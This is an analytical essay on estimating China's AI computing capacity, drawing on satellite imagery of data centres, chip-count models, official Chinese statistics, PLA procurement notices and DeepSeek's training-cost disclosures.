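In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published on 6 November 2026, Ben Cottier of Epoch AI put Horinger's computing capacity at 7 percent of that of Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world. Colossus 2 is in Tennessee and belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, also known as xAI. Epoch AI's database lists it at 1,112,000 H100e and 946 MW, which gives Horinger the same 7 percent of its compute but 18 percent of its power. Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute from each megawatt because its chips are more efficient.

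Horinger's 81,000 H100e is about what the world's largest data centre had two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, the largest in August 2024 was a Google site with about 80,000 H100e, and the record capacity has doubled every seven months since.

Xataka concluded from this that China is short of chips, not electricity. The low compute per megawatt suggests that China lacks the best chips. The empty racks are weaker evidence of a shortage, because Chinese local governments have built data centres that nobody needed. Horinger is not the largest Chinese site in the database, so the 7 percent figure is a comparison of two data centres rather than two countries.

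Epoch's forecasts for the site rely less on satellite images. According to a local government announcement, Building 2 completed its acceptance filing around 23 September 2026. Epoch added three months for installing the servers, so it expects the building to open in late December, which would bring the site to 104,000 H100e. It expects Building 6 in February 2028, for a total of 141,000 H100e and 351 MW. It based that date on the average of how long earlier buildings took and how long a similar one took at Huawei's campus in Wuhu. According to an unconfirmed report, the site could eventually have 50 buildings.

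### Ulanqab and the question of ownership

The owner of the chips at Horinger is not in doubt. VNET, a data centre company, has a larger site at Ulanqab, also in Inner Mongolia, but Epoch AI is much less sure who owns the chips there. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that the site has 123,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) and 221 MW. It says that the chips are "possibly" owned and used by ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, and labels both the ownership and the use "speculative".

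A wrong guess about the owner would also affect the compute estimate, since Epoch uses ownership to infer the type of chip. It assumes Ascend 910Cs at Ulanqab. If the site held Nvidia H20s instead, and had the compute per megawatt that Epoch estimates for Alibaba's site at Zhangbei, its 221 MW would provide about 42,000 H100e, roughly a third of the published figure.

The opening dates are also less certain than Horinger's. Epoch doesn't report moving fans or vapour at Ulanqab. It estimates each opening date by adding three months to the date when satellite images show the building structurally complete. Building 1 was complete in April 2025, so Epoch treats it as operational from 1 July. That may well be right, but the chips could have come late, which is quite possible under export controls, and a finished building could then stand empty for much longer without looking any different.

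### Which features are reliable

The Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that has long studied nuclear sites in satellite images, examined what the method can and cannot do in *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The paper is not fully independent of Epoch, because its author had worked on Epoch's database, but it is more cautious than Epoch about some of the evidence.

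The study found that analysts can usually recognise data halls, substations, generators and cooling towers in images where each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less. Recognising the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires pixels below 30 centimetres. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors and so out of sight. The power plant supplying a data centre may be miles away, and a substation next to a data hall may serve somebody else.

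Satellite images make a data centre's construction easier to follow than its operation. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data centre at Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Satellite images from April and May showed builders still laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but later postponed completion of the "initial" phase to December 2026. Anyone relying on the company's announcements would have counted the site as working more than a year too early.

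A building's exterior changes very little once it is finished. The study treats vehicles only as a sign that staff are probably there, which is a fair objection to Epoch's use of parked cars at Horinger. It also points out that analysts can count cooling towers but can't measure fan speed. A fan that looks smeared in an image therefore shows that the cooling is on, but not whether the building is running at 20 or 90 percent of capacity.

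The study's other case, xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, shows how much documents can improve estimates made from satellite pictures. The local electricity utility had published the capacity of one substation, 150 MW. The pictures showed another substation of about the same size, which probably had a similar capacity. The utility later confirmed plans to supply another 150 MW. Estimates from the cooling equipment alone ranged from about 200 to 500 MW.

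Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz had argued in late 2024 that satellite pictures were of limited use for tracking compute, because it is hard to work out from them the number of chips, their type and their power consumption. The study accepts that pictures cannot show the chips, but defends them as a way to check construction and roughly estimate capacity. Epoch's results since then support a middle position. Its power estimates have held up fairly well, but its chip estimates, at least in China, still depend heavily on other sources.

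### Why China is harder to cover

Most of that other information comes from paperwork, and American sites produce a lot of it. A data centre with diesel generators normally needs an air-quality permit, which states the number and power of the generators. Some permit applications include the blueprints. Epoch had six separate sources on power for OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch settled on 147 MW.

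Epoch has no comparable evidence for Ulanqab. Its estimate uses four high-resolution images, the cooling model, and assumptions about which chips ByteDance could get. It has seven such images of Horinger and only two of Zhangbei. Chinese substations are often indoors, which hides equipment that would help analysts judge their capacity. Permits also reveal future plans, so without them outsiders can say little about a Chinese site until construction begins.

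Some information about Chinese data centres is available. The ceremony at Horinger was public, a local government announced the filing for Building 2, and VNET publicised its agreement with the authorities in Ulanqab. But these announcements were voluntary, whereas American companies have to file permits even if they don't want the publicity. It is therefore easier for Chinese analysts to study American data centres than for American analysts to study Chinese ones.

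Analysts also learned what a data centre looks like mainly from American examples, which have large, flat, pale roofs. But Huawei's campus in Guizhou province, in south-west China, is a cluster of European-style buildings with a clock tower and an arched bridge. In The Star's *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), the news agency AFP called it the company's largest data centre. Dozens of other data centres have gone up in the province in recent years.

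Epoch includes smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance its coverage. Even so, Horinger, Ulanqab and Zhangbei together have computing power equivalent to about 236,000 H100s. That is 8 percent of the 2.8 million that ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates for China, a total that includes chips Chinese users rent abroad.

### Who uses the chips, and for what

Even a perfect chip count would not show who is using the chips. Developers often rent compute from other companies under secret contracts. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, but Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI's competitor Anthropic as the user, which satellite images could not have revealed. Images also cannot distinguish a hall in China that ByteDance rents from one that the army rents, which is the distinction foreign governments care about most.

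Data centres also use less power than their capacity allows, typically 60 to 80 percent of it according to Epoch AI, because of idle time and maintenance. Thermal cameras could help estimate actual use. Epoch already uses drones to check whether some sites are running, but an American institute could hardly do this in Inner Mongolia. The satellite HotSat-2, launched in March 2026, takes thermal pictures with a resolution of up to 3.5 metres, and the Federation of American Scientists suggests testing such pictures on data centres. They might show how heavily a data centre is being used, but not which computations it is running.

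Satellite pictures do not show whether a site trains new models or only runs existing ones. Epoch's only evidence that VNET's Ulanqab campus handles work related to training is VNET's own statement. TechNode (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report that cited people familiar with the matter, said that DeepSeek intends to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in a data centre it is building in Inner Mongolia. DeepSeek would reportedly use the chips to answer users' requests and currently has no plans to train models on them.

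If each chip is as fast as Epoch assumes for Building 6 at Horinger, 160,000 of them would equal a little under 80,000 H100e, about what Horinger has now. They would fill only part of the site, which is meant to draw about a gigawatt of power. The schedule depends on how many chips Huawei can make. Satellites should be able to confirm the buildings and cooling equipment as they appear, but the images would probably look the same if DeepSeek later decided to train a model there after all.

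## Counting China's chips

The Chinese sites that Epoch AI has measured from orbit hold only a small share of the country's chips. For a national total, analysts follow the chips themselves, using Nvidia's accounts, court cases, production estimates and reports of rental deals abroad. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and politics, published a detailed count of this kind in April 2026. Its analyst Aqib Zakaria estimated that China had access to about 2.8 million H100e:

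| Part of the total | Estimate (H100e) | Range (H100e) | Main evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | Accounts of Nvidia and AMD |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 | Court cases, news reports and simulations |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 | Company reports and production estimates |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 | Tenders, news reports and a simulation |
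| Total | 2,842,000 | 1.8 to 4.8 million | |

Legal imports are the best-documented part, because Nvidia and its rival AMD are listed companies and report their sales. The figures are less reliable for the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide until 2022, than for later models it designed for China. Huawei's chips account for more than three quarters of the computing power of Chinese-made chips. Zakaria took the Huawei figures from Epoch AI, which gives 600,000 Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 910C chips, together equivalent to about 700,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip division has sold an estimated 470,000 chips, but they are much less powerful and add only 70,500 H100e.

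About half of the total therefore comes from company records and production estimates. The other half comes from simulations whose inputs are partly guesses.

ChinaTalk gives the total a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. The four low figures in the table add up to 1.75 million and the four high ones to 4.8 million, so Zakaria seems to have got the range by adding them. If the errors in the four parts are unrelated, all four are very unlikely to be low at once, and a real 90 percent range would be narrower. But none of the ranges allows for a mistake in the method. ChinaTalk expresses confidence only that the total is right to within an order of magnitude.

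### Which chips arrived when

American export rules explain much of the mix. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of chip smuggling, and ChinaTalk between them cover most of the sequence:

| Date | What changed | Effect on legal supply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before October 2022 | No general limit on AI chips | A100s and similar AMD chips: 63,000 H100e |
| October 2022 | Limits on chips that combine fast arithmetic with fast links to other chips | A800s and H800s: 155,000 H100e |
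| October 2023 | Much stricter limits on arithmetic speed | H20s and similar AMD chips: 245,000 H100e |
| December 2024 | Controls on the fast memory that AI chips need | Chinese firms had already stockpiled over 10 million units |
| April 2025 | A licence requirement for the H20 | H20 sales stopped |
| July 2025 | Washington lifted the H20 restrictions | China then restricted H20 imports itself |
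| December 2025 to January 2026 | President Trump said Nvidia could sell the faster H200 to approved Chinese customers, and the Commerce Department began to judge applications case by case | No confirmed deliveries by April 2026 |

Nvidia got around the 2022 rule with the H800, which has slower links between chips than the H100 but the same computing speed, so each one counts as one H100e. Chinese customers bought about 116,000 H800s in the year before Washington closed this loophole. They later bought almost 1.5 million H20s, equivalent to only 224,000 H100e.

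The H200 decision could change the total quickly. One H200 can do about as much arithmetic as seven H20s, so 500,000 H200s would more than double China's legal imports. In April 2026, ChinaTalk left pending H200 orders out of its count because they were in "regulatory limbo".

The rules generally allow Chinese companies to rent restricted chips in other countries, with limits on certain users and uses. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, but ChinaTalk was still calling for such a rule more than two years later.

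### Smuggled chips

Analysts estimate smuggling with Monte Carlo simulations, a way of doing arithmetic with numbers that nobody knows exactly. The analyst gives each unknown a range and decides which values within it are more likely. A computer then picks a value for each unknown at random, works out the total, and repeats this many times (200,000 in Zakaria's case). The median is the middle result, and the 90 percent range spans the middle 90 percent of results.

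The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, used this method to estimate smuggling in 2024. According to Epoch AI's description, the model multiplied the number of sellers in China, probably between 38 and 150, by the number of chips each sold in a year, probably between 204 and 12,000. One draw might be 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, for a total of 120,000. The next might be 120 sellers with 4,000 each, for a total of 480,000. More draws make the median more stable but add no information about the actual number of sellers.

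CNAS's median estimate was 140,000 chips. ChinaTalk counted each chip as one H100 equivalent (H100e). Epoch values the 140,000 chips at only about 103,000 H100e, because about a third of the chips in CNAS's model were older A100s. For 2025, ChinaTalk added 312,000 H100e from its own simulation.

The 2025 figure was 240,000 until news of a case involving Supermicro, an American company that builds servers with Nvidia chips. Prosecutors accused several employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of chips to a front company that was sending them on to China. ChinaTalk then raised the lower limit on smuggling in its model, and the median rose by 30 percent because of the new information, not because smuggling had increased. It is also unclear how much of the $2.5 billion worth of chips reached China, because the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth of servers did.

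Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how much computing power was smuggled to China through 2025. The first started with known and alleged export cases, which total about 282,000 H100e. Two of them, Supermicro and a Singaporean cloud company called Megaspeed, make up almost 90 percent of that. Epoch then guessed what share of smuggling is detected, using a median of about 25 percent and a range of 10 to 80 percent, influenced by detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. This method gave a median of about 530,000 H100e. The second built on CNAS's method of multiplying the number of sellers in China by the sales of each, and gave a median of about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

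Epoch's figure is higher than ChinaTalk's 452,000 partly because Epoch counts more chips (466,000 against 378,000, by its own comparison) and partly because it assumes that more of the chips smuggled in 2025 were powerful ones. It assumes that about half of that year's chips were from Blackwell, Nvidia's newest generation at the time. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is worth about 2.5 H100e. Using Epoch's figure in ChinaTalk's count would raise China's total to about 3.05 million.

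### Chips rented abroad

The largest part of ChinaTalk's total is also the least certain. Zakaria started from known projects in South-East Asia, above all a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that ByteDance uses through the American company Oracle. He added ranges for data centres elsewhere and multiplied the result to allow for undiscovered rentals. He asked the four big American cloud companies what share of their compute serves Chinese firms, and none would tell him.

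*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* gives lower and upper limits of 670,000 and 9 million H100e, with the true number likely to be near the lower one. If that is right, ChinaTalk's total falls to about 2.5 million. The upper limit is far above anything journalists have reported, but American officials would need the cloud companies' customer records to rule it out.

### Working backwards from demand

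A day after the supply-side count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, in which Nick Corvino worked out how many chips China would need for the AI it uses. The two authors compared their results only after finishing. Corvino also arrived at about 2.8 million H100e.

He began with inference, the running of finished models. Chatbots, business software, video generation, surveillance and other uses would need about 237,000 H100e working around the clock. Chips in service sit idle part of the time, so he divided by 55 percent and got 431,000. For training, he took the chip-hours DeepSeek had reported for its V3 model, raised them by half because he suspected under-reporting, and multiplied up to cover the other laboratories. That added 128,000 H100e and brought the minimum to about 558,000. Finally, he assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has bought are working at any given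 moment, and divided again:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 = 2.79 million H100e

The last step appears to count idle time twice. The 558,000 already includes chips waiting for requests and training clusters that stand idle for eight months of the year. If 20 percent of the chips are working at any moment, only the working chips should be divided by 20 percent. Averaged over the year, these are 237,000 for inference and about 34,000 for training, which gives a total of only 1.4 million. If Corvino instead meant that only 20 percent of China's chips are in service, the other 80 percent would have to be in transit, in reserve or unused.

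Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on a tour of several leading Chinese companies, concluded that compute shortages were holding them back. That is hard to reconcile with so much idle hardware, but both could be true if the idle chips are in the wrong places. *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), from the Chinese state research institute CAICT, found that the load on AI data centres varied widely and singled out those built by local governments as underused. It does not establish whether the national figure is 20 percent or 50.

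The agreement between ChinaTalk's two estimates is therefore weak evidence. Corvino considered anything from 10 to 30 percent plausible for the final step, which gives totals from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million. Most supply-side counts would have fallen in that range. The estimates also cover different things, since more than a third of Zakaria's total is chips that Chinese companies rent abroad and have little reason to leave idle.

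### The Chinese government's own figure

In a report released on 8 June 2026, China's National Data Administration put the country's total AI computing capacity at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 and ranked it second in the world (Gao, 2026, *报告指出:我国智能算力规模位居全球第二*). One petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second.

To convert this to H100e, one has to know the precision, meaning how many bits the chip uses for each number. An H100 works twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The administration specified 16-bit numbers, known as FP16. An H100 can do 0.989 petaflops at that precision, so:

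1.59 million ÷ 0.989 = about 1.61 million H100e

If the official figure were for 8-bit numbers, it would equal only about 800,000 H100e. If it were for 32-bit numbers, which an H100 handles at about 0.067 petaflops, it would equal 24 million, more than the 20 million that Epoch AI estimated for the whole world. The precision is easy to mistake. China Daily (2026) left it out when reporting a vice-minister's announcement of the same total in January, and the previous year's report, the National Data Administration's *数字中国发展报告（2024年）* (2025), gave China's total computing power in 32-bit terms.

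At 16-bit precision, the official figure is fairly close to ChinaTalk's estimate of about 1.82 million H100e inside China, excluding rented chips. The official figure supports the supply-side count better than Corvino's estimate does, because the Chinese government did not have to guess how many chips sit idle. It is unclear whether the official total includes smuggled chips. Selling them is legal in China, according to Epoch AI, so their owners may have little reason to hide them from Beijing.

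The official growth figures are harder to believe. Huanqiu's *2025中国算力大会* (2025) reported a total of 788,000 petaflops at the end of June 2025, double the figure six months earlier. The increase equals about 811,000 H100e, which is more than all the Ascend chips in ChinaTalk's count. Some of those chips may have arrived earlier and entered service late, or officials may have started to count more data centres. The journalist Gu reported that the research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur had forecast only 1.04 million petaflops for the end of 2025. By June 2026 the official total was 2.19 million petaflops, up 177 percent in a year, according to Xinhua's *赋能千行百业 开启未来新篇* (2026).

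The Chinese authorities can observe much of this capacity directly. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported that a national monitoring platform was connected to about 72 percent of it in March 2026. Foreign analysts have no such access, and some have misread the official numbers. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) compared the March total with the Top500 list of supercomputers and quoted experts who suspected a "dark pool" of compute. But the Top500 ranks individual machines whose owners choose to submit results, and tests them with 64-bit numbers, so it does not count China's AI chips.

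### What Huawei can make

If legal imports stay low, China's total will depend increasingly on Huawei. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026, equal to 880,000 H100e. Nvidia should sell about 5.9 million chips in 2026, equal to 23 million H100e. Measured in H100e, Huawei's output would be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's.

Estimates of Huawei's production have changed a lot. *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) cited reports that Huawei was aiming for 400,000 chips in 2025, half the number Epoch now thinks it made.

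The main limit on Huawei's production of AI chips in 2026 is memory. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Chinese manufacturers are only beginning to make HBM in quantity. Processors are less of a constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, calculated that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC could make tens of millions of dies a year for Huawei's Ascend processors if it used all its advanced production lines for them.

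Epoch therefore used Huawei's sources of memory to estimate its output at 1.5 million chips. About 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can make. Another 430,000 depend on foreign HBM that Huawei stockpiled before the controls of December 2024 or obtained from smugglers in 2025. Only 240,000 use Chinese HBM, and the remaining 80,000 use HBM smuggled in 2026. To estimate the smuggling, Epoch looked for unusual jumps in the revenue of two memory distributors, treated the excess as sales of smuggled HBM, and assumed a price of $15 per gigabyte. It calls the result "highly speculative", but its total matches a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million chips.

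Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. With Chinese HBM alone, Huawei would make the equivalent of about one million H100s a year by 2028, roughly 1 percent of Nvidia's output by then. If Huawei also had smuggled HBM equal to ten times its domestic supply, that share would rise to only 11 percent. These forecasts assume that Huawei will not put slower memory, which it used in some chips in 2026, into many more of them.

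### Why equal H100e are not equally useful

H100e measures peak arithmetic speed, which matters most in training. When a model writes an answer, the chip repeatedly reads the model's parameters from memory, so memory speed often matters more. The H20 has 15 percent of an H100's arithmetic speed but very fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 for serving users. Counting China's 1.5 million H20s as 224,000 H100e therefore understates their usefulness for running a chatbot.

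Huawei's chips perform worse in practice than their specifications suggest. On paper, the 910C has 76 percent of the speed of an Nvidia H100, but DeepSeek measured about 60 percent in its own tests, according to Blablová and Rahman. Developers complain that Huawei's software crashes and is poorly documented. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei engineers, and went back to Nvidia.

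Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that China could make up for weaker chips by using four or ten times as many, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. This argument helps his case for being allowed to sell to China. Huawei does connect many more chips into one system than Nvidia does, and it planned to ship systems of up to 8,192 chips in 2026. But data moves more slowly between distant parts of such a system, and Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge how much this slows it down. Huawei also makes only about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia.

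Smuggled chips are usually powerful models, but Nvidia won't repair them, which makes them risky for anyone building a large cluster. Chips rented abroad include some of the newest models, and the provider maintains them. The delay in sending data between countries should have little effect on large training runs, because the chips mostly exchange data with each other inside the data centre and developers can send their instructions from Beijing. ChinaTalk cited this delay in doubting that Chinese laboratories could use rented chips for such runs, but China's limits on exporting its users' data are probably a bigger obstacle. A foreign government could also order the provider to cut off Chinese customers, whereas it has no such power over a cluster in Inner Mongolia.

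## Reading papers, tenders and company disclosures

These chip counts don't show what China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), do with AI. Some evidence comes from the public notices through which the PLA buys many goods and services. A request for proposals, or tender, describes what a unit wants and invites companies to bid. An award notice names the winner and usually the price. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University in Washington, has collected thousands of both.

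### What the PLA asks for and buys

CSET's *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) identified 343 contracts for AI-related equipment among more than 66,000 purchasing records published in 2020. AI was still a small fraction of what the PLA bought. According to CSET, PLA units and laboratories were working on autonomous undersea vehicles, an area where the United States had long been ahead, and investing more in ways to jam American sensors and networks. Fewer than 8 percent of the 273 suppliers were on the Entity List, a US register of organisations that need a licence to receive controlled American goods.

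McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion*, examined 2,857 award notices from 2023 and 2024. They searched for Chinese terms such as "neural network" and "swarm", then checked the project titles against a second list of keywords and used an OpenAI model to classify each notice against a written definition of "AI-related". A person decided the cases where the two methods gave different results. The definition includes data processing and any hardware that may enable AI, and the second list contains words as general as "data" and "server", so some of these contracts probably have little to do with AI.

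The notices name 1,560 winners. CSET looked more closely at the 338 that won at least twice:

| Kind of supplier | Number | Total value | Average contract | Leading example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,340 | CETC, military electronics (90 contracts) |
| Research institutions | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,438 | Chinese Academy of Sciences (92 contracts) |
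| "Nontraditional vendors" | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,048 | iFlytek Digital, speech recognition (20 contracts) |

McFaul and colleagues concluded that companies outside the old arms industry now play a substantial part in supplying the PLA with AI, which is the aim of military-civil fusion. These companies won the most contracts, 764, but the state-owned companies earned more than twice as much. CSET relied on companies' own reports, labelling any firm "nontraditional" if it did not report state ownership. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden has this label, although its founder came from a state aircraft design institute and two regional governments invested in it.

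CSET also found that nontraditional vendors won 61 percent of the contracts they bid for, almost the same as state-owned companies (63 percent), and took this as a sign of competition. The comparison is weak because the notices list only the three best bids, as CSET acknowledges. The calculation also covers only organisations that had won at least twice, so it leaves out more than 2,000 bidders that never won anything.

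The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20 percent, although CSET's text gives 16 percent. The notices that give a price total only $535.5 million over two years, while China spends several hundred billion dollars a year on its military.

Requests for proposals show more about what the PLA wants to do with AI. For *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) used the same search method to collect more than 9,000 of them from the same two years. PLA units asked for software to predict unrest from news and social media, sensors to find American ships and submarines, tools to make and detect deepfakes, and a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Many requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests the PLA wanted prototypes. Because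 many requests were vague or covered several tasks, Probasco and colleagues did not count them by task. Their finding that the PLA emphasises countering American strengths at sea and in space is therefore a judgement from reading the documents.

The newest studies cover large language models. In October 2025, Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* reported dozens of procurement documents from the previous six months for tools based on DeepSeek's models. McFaul and Bresnick gave examples in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* in April 2026. One unit wanted a DeepSeek model to translate, write documents and analyse flight paths. Another, in Anhui province, wanted a cyber training range with "intelligent attack" functions. A third wanted a DeepSeek-based system to command a group of unmanned vehicles.

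### From a notice to a working system

A request proves that a unit wanted something and was willing to say so publicly, while an award proves that it chose a supplier and, usually, that they agreed a price. Neither shows that the supplier delivered, that the product worked or that anyone uses it. The request for a system to control 80 aircraft suggests that the unit didn't yet have a satisfactory one. Probasco and colleagues say that their documents do not show which projects succeeded.

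Evidence that a system is in service has to come from sources other than papers, tenders and company disclosures. Sichuan Tengden's TB-001 drone is one of the few clear cases of a system in service, because the PLA's Rocket Force has flown it on reconnaissance missions around Japan and Taiwan. It is also one of the first complete weapons systems that the PLA is known to have bought from a company outside the state sector.

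Requests for American chips are also easy to over-read, because a record that names a chip does not always mean that the PLA got one. WireScreen's *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a press release from a company that sells data on Chinese businesses, describes more than 540 military and government procurement records that name a chip model. Nvidia's A100 appears in 177 and the H100 in 58, but WireScreen says that some tenders failed. Some of the awards are better evidence. For example, the National University of Defense Technology, which has been on the Entity List since 2015, awarded a Chinese distributor a contract worth about $55 million for a computing cluster.

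Nvidia replied that advanced AI systems usually need at least a hundred thousand chips, far more than the documents mention, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*. This is a good argument against the idea that the PLA is training a frontier model on these chips, but it does little to address McFaul and Bresnick's concern that the PLA runs models civilian companies have already trained. They cite a PLA laboratory that asked for sixteen H100s to use with mid-sized DeepSeek and Alibaba models. They admit that the documents cannot show how much the PLA uses American chips overall.

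Public documents reveal very little of the trade in restricted chips. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026. ChinaTalk estimated by simulation that the equivalent of 312,000 H100s was smuggled in 2025. C4ADS counted only chips named in a document, and many contracts bundle the chips into larger purchases.

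Secrecy also distorts the picture of who supplies the PLA. The public notices exclude classified purchases, and Probasco and colleagues found no major weapons systems among the requests they studied. The PLA has traditionally bought such systems from state-owned companies without open competition. CSET suspects that the PLA publishes such detailed requests partly to attract commercial firms. If so, a sample of public notices exaggerates the share of military AI that comes from commercial firms, the main subject of the 2025 study.

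Outsiders can't easily check CSET's work, because the requests it quotes are no longer online and it gives no references to individual documents. The 2025 study is also missing a set of contracts from January to April 2023. When the PLA withdraws notices or stops publishing them, a count will fall even if purchases rise. The 20 percent increase in award notices could reflect more publishing as well as more buying.

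### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

Companies disclose more than armies do, but readers can misunderstand their numbers just as badly. In December 2024, DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model put the cost of training at $5.576 million:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per chip-hour = $5.576 million

The chips were Nvidia H800s, and the $2 was an assumed rental price. Almost all the hours (2.664 million) went into pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. DeepSeek used 2,048 chips, so this stage took about 54 days.

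Anyone can check whether the reported hours are plausible. Training takes roughly six calculations for each active parameter and each token of text. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations. To finish in the reported hours, each chip would have had to average 343 trillion calculations per second, about a sixth of an H800's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, the format DeepSeek used for most of the work. That rate is plausible, but the calculation cannot reveal runs that DeepSeek left out.

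DeepSeek's report stated that the figure covered only the official training of V3 and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries, data and chip purchases. At an illustrative $30,000 each, 2,048 chips would cost about $61 million.

Many commentators overlooked these limits in January 2025, after DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3. They treated $5.6 million as the cost of R1, or of everything DeepSeek had done, and compared it with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres. On 27 January Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value. A fairer comparison is with one training run of an American model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He had an interest in playing down a competitor's achievement, but his figure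 measures something similar. It suggests that DeepSeek's training was several times cheaper, while the comparison with data-centre spending had suggested a gap of hundreds of times.

*The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* (Cunningham, 2026) says the final training run may account for a fifth or less of the computing used to develop a model. If that held for V3, DeepSeek would have used at least 14 million chip-hours, worth $28 million at $2 per chip-hour.

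Cunningham also examined a disclosure by Meituan, a Chinese delivery company. Meituan said it had trained LongCat 2.0, a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, on more than 50,000 Chinese-made chips. It did not name the chips but said each had less memory than an H800, which has 80 gigabytes. That rules out Huawei's 910C, which has 128 gigabytes, and suggests the older 910B, which has 64, or a similar chip. LongCat uses only about 48 billion parameters at a time and was trained on 35 trillion tokens, so training took about 10²⁵ calculations. Cunningham estimated that 50,000 such chips would need about 33 days.

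Meituan's account is therefore technically possible, and Zakaria's count of 600,000 Ascend 910B chips leaves plenty of room for a cluster of that size. But Meituan did not publish how long the run took, what share of the chips' speed it achieved or how many failures occurred. No one has independently confirmed its statement that the run finished without going back to an earlier saved version. LongCat also scores below frontier models in outside tests, so the case shows that China can complete a very large training run on its own chips, but not how efficiently.

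### The leaked DeepSeek transcript

DeepSeek raised money from institutional investors for the first time in July 2026. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, answered their questions for about four hours, and a transcript of the private meeting soon circulated online. Bloomberg reported on 25 July that DeepSeek had paused its next funding round and that Liang was frustrated by the leak. This suggests that the transcript is genuine, but Liang's claims in it may not all be true, because he wanted money from the investors he was addressing.

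In the transcript, Liang says that DeepSeek had been allocated about 16,000 Huawei chips, equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Cunningham tested this statement and two questions that follow from it:

| Claim or question | What Cunningham used to check it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Four Huawei chips equal one Nvidia chip | Specifications, a public speed test and his own model | Reasonable for running models, much too generous for training |
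| Could 16,000 Huawei chips serve DeepSeek's users? | DeepSeek's estimated revenue and published prices | Plausible |
| Did DeepSeek pre-train V4 on Huawei chips? | Company statements and a Reuters report | Not established |
| DeepSeek was allocated 16,000 chips | No independent evidence | Unverified |

The four-to-one ratio depends on the task. In Cunningham's model, Nvidia's GB300 answers requests about three times as fast as Huawei's Ascend 950DT, so 16,000 Huawei chips would match about 5,000 of Nvidia's. In training it is eight to ten times as fast, so they would match only 1,600 to 2,000. As a rough check, a rack of 72 GB300s processed about 79 billion tokens a day in a speed test, or 1.1 billion per chip. Cunningham's realistic estimate for the Huawei chips works out at 190 to 300 million each, a ratio of about four to six, but the test settings favoured Nvidia.

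To estimate demand, Cunningham divided DeepSeek's estimated revenue by its prices and got 3 to 10 trillion tokens a day, excluding the free chat service. The 16,000 chips could handle 3 to 5 trillion if they ran only V4 Pro, and 11 to 17 trillion if they mostly ran the smaller V4 Flash. These figures are consistent, but nearly all of them are estimates, and Cunningham had not yet published the details of his model.

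The leak does not establish where DeepSeek pre-trained V4, which is the most important question for export controls. Reuters had reported that DeepSeek used Huawei chips for some of the training, but that could mean only the later stages, in which a model mostly generates and scores practice answers. Huawei's chips do that work comparatively well. Cunningham thinks DeepSeek still keeps its Nvidia chips for the most important runs.

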